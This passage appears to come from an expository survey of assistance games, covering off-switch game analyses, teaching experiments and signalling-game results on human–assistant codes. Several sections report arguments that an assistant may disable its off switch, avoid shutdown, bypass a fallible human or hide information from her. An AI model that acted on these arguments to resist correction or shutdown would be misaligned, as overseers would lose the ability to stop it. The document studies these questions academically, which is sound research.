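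After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward, and its estimate of the person's preferences was closer to the truth on two other measures (p < 0.0001 for these differences). On the two measures of accuracy, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers interpret as a sign that simpler preferences are easier to teach. The experiment is evidence that teaching helps the robot, but the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned and could calculate what to show it, so the result doesn't show that people would teach this way.

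*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) adds a teacher who makes mistakes. A simulated person and an assistant cook together, but only the person knows which of four recipes she wants. Both can chop and slice, but only the assistant can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one version, she acts as though the assistant were not learning from her. In the other, she follows the Boltzmann formula but counts what the assistant will learn as part of an action's value, and the assistant interprets her actions accordingly. The table shows how often they cooked the right dish.

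| Her reliability (β) | She ignores the assistant's learning | She teaches and the assistant expects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes little difference when her choices are close to random, but at β = 5 it more than doubles the success rate. The assistant in the right-hand column has an exact model of her, including her value of β.

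### Why an assistant would keep its off switch

Stuart Russell, who helped introduce CIRL, has said that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed goal may therefore have a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

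*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the shared payoff to an assistant that a human can switch off. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can act without consulting her, for an expected payoff of E[U]. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

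A rational human lets the assistant proceed when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative. Waiting therefore has an expected payoff of E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting does at least as well on average as either alternative. If the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose a coffee machine is considering a permanent switch to decaf. The switch is worth 3 to the owner if she wants to cut down on caffeine and −3 if she doesn't, and the machine thinks the probability that she wants to cut down is p. Going ahead has an expected payoff of 3p − 3(1 − p), or 6p − 3. Waiting for her decision has an expected payoff of 3p, because she blocks the switch whenever it would be bad. At p = 0.8, going ahead is worth 1.8 and waiting is worth 2.4.

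Waiting is still better at p = 0.99, but only by 0.03. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern for an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, waiting adds about 0.08 to the payoff. Raising the standard deviation to 3 increases the gain to 0.76, while raising the mean to 3 and keeping the standard deviation at 1 reduces it to about 0.0004. The theorem guarantees that an uncertain assistant has some incentive to wait for a rational human, but the incentive can be tiny.

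### When the human makes mistakes

The guarantee disappears if the human sometimes makes the wrong decision. Suppose the owner makes a mistake with probability ε, whether the change to decaf is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

3p(1 − ε) − 3(1 − p)ε = 3(p − ε)

Waiting is worth more than the 6p − 3 from going ahead when ε, her chance of making a mistake, is below 1 − p, and more than the 0 from switching off when ε is below p. If the machine goes ahead, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should wait for her only if she would be wrong less often than that. At p = 0.8, going ahead is worth 1.8. Waiting is worth 2.1 if she makes a mistake one time in ten, 1.8 if she makes one two times in ten, and 1.5 if she makes one three times in ten.

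Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant that is certain about U has no reason to avoid waiting for the human's decision if she is perfectly rational, but should bypass her if there is any chance she will get it wrong. Bypassing the human is sometimes the right thing to do. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, and they say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

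Deference also depends on the human's actions reflecting what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, ε would be a half and the assistant would learn nothing about her preferences from her decision, so waiting could never be better than both alternatives.

The simple comparison of error rates works because the gain from a good outcome equals the loss from a bad one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the decision depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case. Waiting is better than going ahead if the expected harm the human would prevent is greater than the expected benefit the human would wrongly block.

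Suppose the machine is 95% sure that she wants decaf, but a wrong switch would lower her payoff by 30. She makes mistakes 10% of the time, twice as often as the machine would. Going ahead is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 30, or 1.35. Waiting is still worth more, about 2.42, because she would probably stop a wrong switch.

People may also be more careful when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the owner would make the wrong decision about 5% of the time if the outcomes were worth 3 and −3, and 27% of the time if they were worth 1 and −1. The machine should therefore wait for her unless it is more than about 95% confident in the first case, or 73% in the second.

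In this model, the assistant's reason to defer to a fallible human can therefore disappear as it learns. In the café example from the previous section, an owner with β = 1 ordered the drink she liked 73% of the time, and two espresso orders made the machine 88% sure of her taste. If it could now either serve espresso or let her order again, it should serve espresso, because its guess is more likely to be right than her next order.

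Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify a related weakness. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of further information about U. If there were another source, the assistant might do better by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself.

Designers can't fix this by making an assistant as uncertain as possible. Suppose an assistant has good evidence for a 95% belief that its owner wants decaf, but its designer makes it act as if the probability were 50%. If she makes mistakes 20% of the time, the assistant will wait and get a payoff of 2.25, when going ahead would have given it 2.7. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the payoff was highest when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced the payoff more when the assistant had more actions to choose from, since it also had to decide which one to propose.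 The researchers also warn that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct.

### Learning before deferring

The original off-switch game gives the assistant a belief about U. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a step in which the assistant learns from the human's choices. The human first gives the assistant a set of her choices between pairs of options, which it uses to estimate her preferences. The assistant then considers replacing her current option with a new one. It can make the replacement immediately, keep the current option, or let her decide. Her choices are noisy, especially when two options are almost equally good.

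Their conclusions about deference match those of the 2016 paper. An uncertain assistant should always let a perfectly rational human decide. If the human makes mistakes, an assistant with no uncertainty should never defer to her, while an uncertain one should defer if its uncertainty is large enough compared with her errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) had already reached the same conclusions, and left open what happens when the human and the assistant interact repeatedly.

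Benavoli and colleagues criticise the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues for treating a human who errs as someone who tries to minimise her own payoff. This is an odd way to describe a person, but it doesn't affect the calculations above, because with only two options a mistake always means picking the worse one. They also make the more substantial point that the assistant in the 2017 analysis never learns about the human's preferences, so the analysis can't show how the learning method affects deference.

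Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated sets of preferences. In each simulation, the assistant saw 30 noisy choices and used four methods to estimate what the human wanted. One method produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and an assistant using it never deferred. The other three also estimated uncertainty, and assistants using them made similar decisions to one another, sometimes deferring. The proof already implies that an assistant with a single estimate will never defer to a noisy human, so the simulation mainly confirms that even a rough measure of uncertainty can change the assistant's behaviour.

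Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for each message. As with the question at the café, consulting the owner is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the penalty. In the decaf example with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the penalty must be below 0.3. An assistant that is already certain should bypass even a perfectly rational owner, since her decision can't improve the outcome. They conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalise an assistant for contacting them.

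Reporting her preferences honestly isn't always the human's best choice in an assistance game, although some researchers argue that it is and that she has no reason to deceive the assistant. In the paperclip game, when θ is 0.49, an honest choice would be two staples, but she does better by making one of each. She still has no reason to steer the assistant towards an outcome she doesn't want.

Other versions change what the assistant learns or what the players know. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many states. Its assistant learns from rewards when to act and when to ask, so deference no longer depends on uncertainty about the human's preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human has limited information about the world, an assistant may avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight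 Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies the case where the human and the assistant each have private information.

### Two codes for the same payoff

A shared payoff doesn't determine what each action means, which is why the coffee machine and its owner could attach opposite meanings to the same button press. In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a person has a red button and a blue button, and the assistant can pick up a red object or a blue one. The obvious code is to press the button that matches the object she wants. The reversed code is also an equilibrium. If she expects the assistant to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue when she wants red.

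The same is true in the paperclip game, even though the human's actions there have some value of their own. Suppose she makes two staples when she prefers paperclips, and the assistant responds with 90 paperclips. Each player's policy is a best response to the other's, and she now makes one of each when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88. The expected total is about 68.28, roughly 1 less than under the obvious code, because she usually makes the item she values less.

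Suppose she uses the obvious code and the assistant uses the reversed one. She makes two paperclips because she wants paperclips, and the assistant makes 90 staples. The expected total falls to about 24.80, less than half the 51.5 they would get if the assistant ignored her.

The coordinator from the previous section would avoid this problem, but designers can't program people to follow its instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the optimal policies might still help train people to teach better. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* suggests that people often settle on a "focal point", a solution that stands out as natural, such as matching the colours. An assistant would need to know which solutions people find natural, and the payoff function doesn't contain that information. The obvious code in the paperclip game has a small advantage, but even that would disappear if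 messages had no direct effect on the payoff.

### Literal and pedagogic assistants

A designer still has to decide how an assistant should interpret people before it has agreed on any code with them. Milli and Dragan compare a literal assistant, which assumes that the human is just pursuing her own goal, with a pedagogic assistant, which assumes that she is trying to teach it. They prove that wrongly assuming she is just pursuing her goal is never worse than wrongly assuming she is teaching.

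Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the assistant's best response to her. The pedagogic human, H₁, changes her behaviour in a way that does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ did. R₁, the pedagogic assistant, is the best response to H₁. If U(H, R) is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her. The second holds because H₁ is defined to do at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does. The last holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal assistant with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic assistant with a literal human. The proof works for any common-payoff game and doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational, as long as her attempt to teach doesn't lower the payoff.

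The two mismatches can be equally good. In the paperclip game, literal and pedagogic assistants respond identically to her items, so it doesn't matter which one the designer chooses. The choice does matter in the earlier example of walking on grass, with its 50% prior. Suppose the assistant makes its own journey after watching hers. Crossing the grass is worth 10 to the person if she allows it and −2 if she doesn't, and taking the pavement is worth 0.

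A literal assistant that sees her take the pavement still assigns a probability of one in three to grass being allowed. Crossing has an expected value of 10/3 − 4/3, or 2, so it crosses. A pedagogic assistant that sees the same choice concludes that grass is forbidden and stays on the pavement. Both cross if they see her on the grass. The expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Literal assistant | Pedagogic assistant |
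|---|---|---|
| **Pedagogic human** | 4 | 5 |
| **Literal human** | 4 | 2.5 |

The pedagogic assistant gains 1 if the person teaches, as it assumes, and loses 1.5 if they don't. With these numbers, it is the better choice only if more than 60% of people teach. The proof compares the two mismatches, so a designer can't use it to learn how common each kind of person is.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two assumptions on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants moved around a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan used the recorded moves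 to see how often literal and pedagogic assistants would infer the right rules.

As the theory predicted, the pedagogic assistant did worse with people who were not teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. But the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant. In simulations where the human followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic assistant did better.

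One explanation is that people differ in how they teach. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70% of the participants who were asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's barely changed. But the pedagogic assistant would still have been ahead, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

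Milli and Dragan found that modelling people as a mixture of literal and pedagogic predicted the participants' moves much better, but didn't make the assistant any better at inferring the rules. They also give a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring preferences. The better predictor matches the observed behaviour exactly, but the assistant's prior treats two preferences as equally common when one is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the better predictor would also be better at inference. The example therefore shows why a human model needs to be judged together with the prior it will be used with.

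Milli and Dragan suggest that designers should make assistants easier for people to teach, instead of relying on more elaborate assumptions about how people teach. A literal assistant has an advantage because a person can learn how it responds and adjust what she shows it. In the paperclip game, an assistant that first takes her choices literally also rules out the reversed code. When she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 more, and her best response to it is the obvious code with a little teaching near the middle. But the people in the experiment were teaching another person, so the data can't show how well they would adapt to a machine that takes them literally.

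## Sender–receiver versions and what they leave out

The paperclips and staples in the last section carried information, but the person also wanted them for their own sake, so she had to give up a little value to teach. In a simpler kind of game, one player knows something and sends a message that serves only to inform, the other reads it and acts, and both receive the same payoff. The philosopher David Lewis described games like this in his 1969 book *Convention*, long before anyone defined an assistance game. They are small enough to solve by hand and show how two players who want the same thing can still fail to understand each other, but they leave out much of what an assistant does.

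### Four restrictions

Four restrictions turn the 2016 definition into a sender–receiver game.

- The game lasts one round. Each player acts once, so the transition probabilities and the discount factor no longer matter.
- The human moves first, and the assistant sees what she did. Its policy is then just a list with one reply for each of her possible actions.
- Her action has no value of its own. The payoff R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) shrinks to R(aᴬ; θ), and her action becomes a message.
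- Only the assistant acts on the world.

The last two restrictions are easy to confuse. A button press that tires the owner breaks the third, and one that switches the machine off breaks the fourth.

The sender–receiver version keeps only a prior over θ, a set of messages, a set of assistant actions and a payoff for each action under each θ. Economists call the messages *cheap talk* because sending one does not itself change the payoff and they have no built-in meaning. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes the same division of labour, in which the sender has the information but can only signal, and the receiver chooses an action after seeing only the signal. The standard Lewis signalling game has equal numbers of preferences, messages and actions. Each preference has one right action, which gives a payoff of 1, and every other action gives 0.

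Each restriction removes something that earlier sections relied on.

| Restriction | What it removes |
|---|---|
| One round | Later correction. The owner can't complain about the first cup, and the machine can't use today's order tomorrow. |
| The human moves first | Questions. The machine can't ask which drink she wants before she presses, or offer her choices that would reveal it. |
| Her action has no value of its own | Costly demonstrations. She never has to choose between doing a job well and showing how she likes it done. |
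| Only the assistant acts on the world | Physical consequences of her actions. She can't start the pie herself, use up the milk or press an off switch. |

In a standard Lewis game, the meaning of a message is pure convention. With three drinks and three buttons, there are six ways to match buttons to drinks, and each is an equally good, perfect code. With ten drinks and ten buttons, there are more than 3.6 million. If an owner and a machine each picked one of the six codes at random, she would get the right drink a third of the time on average, which is no better than if the machine ignored her message.

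### Three drinks and two buttons

Real codes usually have fewer messages than there are things to say. Suppose the owner wants a latte, a cappuccino or a tea, each with probability one third, and the machine has only two buttons. The drink she wants is worth 1 to her and the other two are worth 0. The machine can also make a flat white, which is worth 0.8 to someone who wants a latte or a cappuccino and 0 to someone who wants tea.

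With two buttons, the machine can offer at most two different drinks. The table shows what she gets from several pairs of replies if she always presses the button that is better for her.

| Replies to the two buttons | She wants a latte | She wants a cappuccino | She wants tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat white, tea | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Latte, tea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Latte, flat white | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
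| Flat white for both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 |

The first row shows the best code, in which she presses left if she wants either kind of coffee and right if she wants tea. A third button would raise the average to 1. The last row shows the best the machine can do if it ignores the buttons.

Both of these are equilibria. Under the best code, a left press means a latte or a cappuccino with equal probability, so a flat white is worth 0.8 and either exact drink only 0.5. A right press means tea for certain. She can't gain by pressing the other button either, so any player who changed policy alone would lower the payoff.

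Suppose she presses left whichever drink she wants. The machine learns nothing from the press, so its best reply is a flat white. If it would also make a flat white after a right press, she has no reason to press differently. This is called a *pooling* equilibrium because she sends the same message whatever her preference. The pair loses a third of a point per cup, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

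*Partial pooling* means that some preferences share a message while others have their own. The best code is an example, since the two coffees share a button. With three tastes and two buttons, some sharing is unavoidable, and this code groups the two tastes that lose the least payoff when confused. But partial pooling can also leave the players stuck with a worse code. Suppose she presses left for a latte and right for a cappuccino or tea, and the machine serves a latte after left and tea after right. After a right press, tea and a cappuccino each have an expected payoff of 0.5, and a flat white only 0.4. Neither player can improve on this alone, so this code is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 0.67.

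Which preferences it is best to confuse depends on the payoff. Milli and Dragan describe a variant in which the human and assistant score points for the accuracy of the assistant's inference instead of the value of its actions. In the drinks example, an assistant that has to name the owner's taste will be right two times in three, whichever two tastes share a button. A code that pools cappuccino with tea would therefore score as well as the best code, although the owner's drinks would be worth 0.2 less on average.

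### What holds in the full game

Every sender–receiver game is a very restricted assistance game, so no theorem about all assistance games can rule out a failure that occurs in some sender–receiver game. A shared payoff therefore doesn't guarantee a good code, or even one that conveys anything. Similarly, if finding the best code in sender–receiver games is computationally hard, solving assistance games in general is at least as hard.

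Claims about all sender–receiver games carry over less well to assistance games. For example, ignoring the messages is always an equilibrium in a game of pure cheap talk, but ignoring the person is not an equilibrium in the paperclip game. If the assistant ignored her and always made the mixed batch, the person would make the items she valued most. Her items would then reveal something about θ, so the assistant would do better by responding to them.

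Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives a small example of the same effect. Each of two messages carries no penalty in one state and a penalty of 0.3 in the other. If the receiver ignores the messages, the sender will use whichever one has no penalty in the current state. The message then reveals the state, which gives the receiver a reason to start listening. The players may still not settle on this code, because the reversed code, in which the sender always incurs the 0.3 penalty, is also an equilibrium.

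The trap can get deeper if sending a message reduces the payoff by the same amount whatever the sender knows. In another of Skyrms's examples, two states have probabilities of one third and two thirds. Sending one message reduces the sender's payoff by 0.3, sending the other has no effect on it, and listening reduces the receiver's payoff by 0.1. If both deductions came out of a single shared payoff, as they would in an assistance game, the pair would score 0.67 by ignoring each other and 0.8 by communicating. But whichever player tried to communicate first would lower the score to 0.57.

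Having too few messages also matters less when the game has more than one round and θ stays the same. On the first morning, the owner with two buttons can separate coffee from tea, and on the second she can separate latte from cappuccino, so the loss of 0.13 applies only to the first cup.

Sender–receiver games have no counterpart to deference. In the off-switch game, the assistant moves first and the human can stop it, which breaks the second and fourth restrictions. A designer therefore can't infer from the good or bad codes above whether an assistant will accept correction.

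### Whether trial and error finds the good code

Lewis assumed that both players choose their policies rationally and that the situation is common knowledge. Skyrms replaced rational choice with evolution and simple learning. In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, Huttegger (2007) argues that the evolutionary approach better explains how simple communication arises. The evolutionary approach is also closer to the situation of an owner with a new machine, who has several equally good codes available and no chance to agree on one with the machine beforehand.

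The usual model is the *replicator dynamics*. A large population of senders and a large population of receivers meet at random. If xᵢ is the share of senders who use policy i, W(Sᵢ) is that policy's average payoff and W(S) is the average over all senders, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [W(Sᵢ) − W(S)]

Policies that do better than average become more common, and the rest decline. The receivers' policies change according to the same equation. Skyrms notes that the equation can also describe people who copy successful neighbours, or a limiting case of reinforcement learning.

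With two equally likely preferences, two messages and two actions, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. This changes if one preference is much more common. Suppose that seven in ten customers of the original coffee machine prefer milky coffee, and that pressing the button is free. A machine that serves espresso after a press gains only if more than half of those who press want espresso. If presses have little to do with taste, only about 30% do, so machines that respond to the button do worse than machines that ignore it, and their numbers fall. Once nearly every machine ignores the button, customers gain almost nothing from letting their taste decide whether they press it. Skyrms reports that a substantial share of starting points can lead to this outcome, called pooling.

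The flat white can cause the same problem when tastes are equally common. A machine that always makes one already does fairly well, so making tea when someone presses the right button is an improvement only if more than 44% of the people who press it want tea.

Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, simulated the case with three equally likely preferences, three messages and no compromise drink. About 4.7% of starting points ended in partial pooling. In coffee terms, latte and cappuccino drinkers share one button, while tea drinkers use the other two interchangeably. The average payoff is 2/3, although three buttons are enough for a perfect code. The shared button gives a cappuccino drinker what she wants about half the time and the tea buttons never do, so she has no reason to try them, and tea drinkers keep a button they don't need.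 Proofs by Huttegger and by Pawlowitsch confirm that these are real end points of the dynamics, not a result of stopping the simulations too early.

A little random variation helps populations settle on a code. Huttegger and colleagues added a 1% mutation rate to the game with two equally likely preferences. All the pooling equilibria, in which messages are ignored, collapsed into a single point where every policy is equally common. That point is unstable, and populations that leave it settle near a perfect code, which about 98.7% of each side uses. But Skyrms warns that pooling may survive the mutation when one preference is much more common than the other.

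*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* reports a similar pattern for urn learning, in which a player becomes more likely to repeat whatever has just worked. Players with two states always approach a perfect code, but with more states they can end in pooling, especially if some states are more common than others. Penalties for failure and some kinds of mutation make pooling less likely. An assistant that occasionally tries an unusual reply may therefore help its user escape a poor code, though it will get some drinks wrong.

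Computer scientists working on *emergent communication* train artificial agents in the same Lewis games. According to a review in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, their experiments have mostly examined how training choices affect the efficiency of the resulting code. Game theorists and biologists have studied convergence, but they rarely work out how fast it happens and can't guarantee that the players will reach the best code.

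### Learning a code with a guarantee

That July 2026 paper, by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan and colleagues at Berkeley, offers guarantees of both kinds. They study a one-round game that the same human and assistant play T times. In each round the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees her action and replies, and both receive a payoff between 0 and 1. Her action may affect the payoff directly, so demonstrating a preference can again lower the payoff. Nature fixes the preferences for all rounds before the first one, and they may differ from round to round.

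The game also differs from the 2016 definition in that the assistant sees the payoff after every round, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ruled out. It sees only the payoff of the reply it gave, whereas the human, who knows θ, can work out what every other reply would have earned. Because her taste may change, the assistant has to learn her code instead of her taste.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a weaker version of the assistance regret described earlier, in which the players have to match only a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

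α-regret = α × (total of the best fixed pair) − (total the players earned)

If this grows more slowly than T, the average payoff eventually reaches at least α times the best average. Their algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

#### Why 63%

The limit comes from the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection, for a given k, so that together they contain as many elements as possible.

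Suppose the owner has six equally likely tastes and the machine can make three drinks. Drink A satisfies tastes 1, 2, 3 and 4, drink B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and drink C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. With two buttons, the machine has to choose two drinks. B and C together satisfy all six tastes. A natural shortcut is to pick the drink that satisfies the most tastes and then the one that adds the most, but this picks A and then B or C, which satisfies only five.

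In pure signalling games, this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best payoff. With k buttons, each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best code, so after k picks at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap is left. That limit is a quarter for two buttons and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as the number of buttons grows. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction for maximum coverage unless P = NP.

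Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any coverage problem can be rewritten as an assistance game. The elements become equally likely preferences, the sets become the assistant's actions, and the human sends one of k messages. The payoff is 1 if the set the assistant chooses contains the human's preference and 0 otherwise. Her message affects the payoff only through the assistant's choice.

Any choice of k sets gives a code in which the human names the first chosen set that contains her preference and the assistant plays that set. They earn exactly the share of elements that the sets cover. Conversely, an assistant with k possible messages can use at most k sets, so no human policy can earn more than the share those sets cover. Randomising doesn't help, because some fixed list of replies does at least as well against any human policy. The two problems therefore have the same best value,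 and an efficient way to beat 1 − 1/e in the game would also beat it in the puzzle.

The same barrier applies to learning. If an efficient pair of learners had low regret at a higher α, someone could run them on random preferences from a coverage problem and check the codes they produced. At least one code would probably be good enough to settle the coverage problem. Such learners therefore can't exist unless RP = NP, an analogue of P = NP for randomised algorithms.

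Earlier hardness results for assistance games came from planning over many steps, but this one holds even for a single round of cheap talk. The difficulty comes from deciding which preferences should share a message. Pure signalling is easy when there are at least as many messages as preferences, because each preference can have its own message.

A 63% guarantee is modest. In the example with three drinks and two buttons, the best code earns 0.867 per round, so the guarantee is about 0.548. Ignoring the buttons earns almost as much, 0.533, and the inferior code earns 0.67, well above the guarantee.

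#### The algorithm

The number of policy pairs grows very quickly. With ten preferences, five human actions and ten assistant actions, there are nearly a trillion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first look for the best pair as if one planner controlled both players. The planner only needs to choose the assistant's reply to each human action, because the human's best response to any list of replies is easy to compute. Each list is a set of action pairs, and its value under θ is the payoff of the best pair in it.

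This value has diminishing returns. For an owner who wants a latte, adding a latte to an empty list raises the payoff from 0 to 1, but adding it to a list with a flat white raises it only from 0.8 to 1. Mathematicians call such functions *submodular*, and algorithms exist for maximising them approximately.

The planner's algorithm works with blends, such as a left button that is 60% flat white and 40% latte. After each round, it improves the blend by standard methods for smooth problems, then randomly rounds it to a real list of replies. A blend's smooth payoff can be higher than the average payoff of the lists it is rounded to. Suppose a machine has n buttons and the blend gives each a 1/n share of latte. The smooth payoff counts these shares as one whole latte. But if each button gets a latte independently with probability 1/n, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is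 75% for two buttons and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as n grows. The paper's rounding method keeps at least 1 − 1/e of the blend's value on average.

#### Two learners instead of one planner

In the actual game, nobody controls both players. Because the human knows all the past preferences, she can run the planner's algorithm privately and play her half of its current plan. The assistant doesn't see the plan. It keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns by trial and error which reply gives the highest payoff.

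If she changed her code every morning, the assistant could never catch up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore modify the planner's algorithm so that it changes plan only about √T times in T rounds. An assistant that has to adapt to p changes loses about √(Tp) in total, which is T^(3/4) when p = √T. Leaving out constants and logarithms, 10,000 rounds bring about 100 changes and a total loss of about 1,000, or 10% of the number of rounds. Over 100 million rounds, that share falls to about 1%.

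The loss shrinks to about √T if the players agree beforehand on a way to announce changes to the human's plan. They share a random sequence of human actions, which serves as an alarm, and a codebook that translates further sequences into lists of replies. When her plan changes, she performs the alarm and then spells out the new list. With two buttons, four drinks and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 27 presses and the new list takes four. She makes these presses regardless of what she wants to drink, so the pair may lose up to 31 cups for each change.

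The alarm is long enough that the probability of it appearing by accident is at most 1/T. Ignoring constant factors, a loss of √T over 10,000 rounds is 100, or 1% of the number of rounds. No pair of algorithms can improve on the √T rate, and it is not known whether players can reach that rate without a prior agreement.

These rates describe the very long run. For two buttons and four drinks, if the hidden constant in the T^(3/4) bound were 1, the bound would exceed the largest possible loss until several hundred million rounds had passed, though real learners may do much better than a worst-case bound. A more serious difficulty is that the human has to run an elaborate optimisation algorithm, which few people will do, while the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the payoffs it receives. Even if she doesn't run her algorithm, the assistant's does nearly as well as the best replies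 to whatever codes she uses, provided that she changes them rarely and not in response to the assistant's behaviour.

#### Preferences that respond to the players

The guarantee depends on nature fixing the preferences in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning can fail if nature chooses each preference after seeing how the players have behaved. In their example, the assistant scores 1 for naming the current preference and 0 otherwise, and there is one fewer message than there are preferences.

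With three preferences and two messages, the best fixed code in hindsight is right at least two thirds of the time, because it can leave out the rarest preference. But the players choose their policies independently. For the assistant to understand a preference more than half the time, there must be a message that it reads as that preference more than half the time. No message can do this for two preferences, so the assistant understands at least one preference no more than half the time. Nature can choose such a preference in every round, and the players then score below the best fixed code by an average of at least 2/3 − 1/2, or one sixth of a point per round. With ten preferences and nine messages, the gap is at least 0.4 points per round.

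This proof compares the players with the full payoff of the best code. If they are compared with 63% of that payoff instead, the same argument gives a lasting loss only if there are at least five preferences. The argument also needs an opponent who knows both players' policies and picks the preference they handle worst. A customer whose preference drifts because of what the machine serves is much less hostile than this opponent, but the guarantee doesn't cover her either.

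### Why she chose this message

People usually start with words that already have meanings rather than with meaningless buttons. Listeners also consider why a speaker chose one word over another, which linguists call *pragmatic* inference. This can let speaker and listener settle on a code without trial and error.

Suppose the machine has three buttons labelled "coffee", "milky" and "chocolate", and the owner wants an espresso, a latte or a hot chocolate. "Coffee" is true of the espresso and the latte, "milky" of the latte and the hot chocolate, and "chocolate" only of the hot chocolate. If she presses "milky", a machine that uses only the labels can't distinguish between a latte and a hot chocolate. But someone who wanted hot chocolate could have pressed "chocolate", which would have left no doubt, so "milky" suggests a latte. And if latte drinkers press "milky", then "coffee" suggests an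 espresso.

Milli and Dragan write this kind of reasoning as a pair of equations, in which d is the message and r is what the human wants:

assistant's belief in r after d ∝ probability that she sends d when she wants r

her next probability of sending d when she wants r ∝ assistant's belief in r after d

Here ∝ means "proportional to". This form assumes that all preferences are equally likely initially. The process begins with a literal human, who here presses a true label at random. The assistant forms beliefs about her, and a more careful human then favours messages that work well with those beliefs. These two steps then repeat.

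| Steps of reasoning about her choice | "Coffee" means espresso | "Milky" means latte | "Chocolate" means hot chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, she presses any true label | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| One | 71% | 64% | 100% |
| Two | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Three | 80% | 78% | 100% |

With more steps, all three figures approach 100%. If she always pressed the label that gave the literal assistant the strongest belief in the truth, one step would be enough.

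Pragmatic inference can do worse than literal inference if people don't choose their words this carefully. If a mocha is also available, and is worth 0.8 to anyone who wants a latte or a hot chocolate, a literal machine serves the mocha after "milky", while a pragmatic one serves a latte. When the owner picks the most informative label, the pragmatic machine gets a payoff of 1 and the literal one gets 0.93. When the owner presses any true label, the pragmatic machine gets 0.67 and the literal one gets 0.77. The experiment with coloured tiles suggests that some owners won't choose their labels carefully.

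The method also needs messages that start with some meaning. If the buttons have no labels and the literal human presses them at random, regardless of what she wants, the assistant's first belief after a press is the same as its prior. A human who takes that belief into account has no reason to favour any button, so every later step gives the same result. Reasoning about why she chose a message can make a partly informative code more informative, but with unlabelled buttons the result is still pooling.

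## When human and assistant each know something the other does not

In most of the games so far, the assistant has had almost nothing to tell the human, because she saw everything it saw. But real assistants, like the coffee machine that detected sour milk behind a closed lid, often know things their users don't. Even if both receive the same payoff, the best assistant may now hide things from her or act without waiting for her approval.

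### Two views of one world

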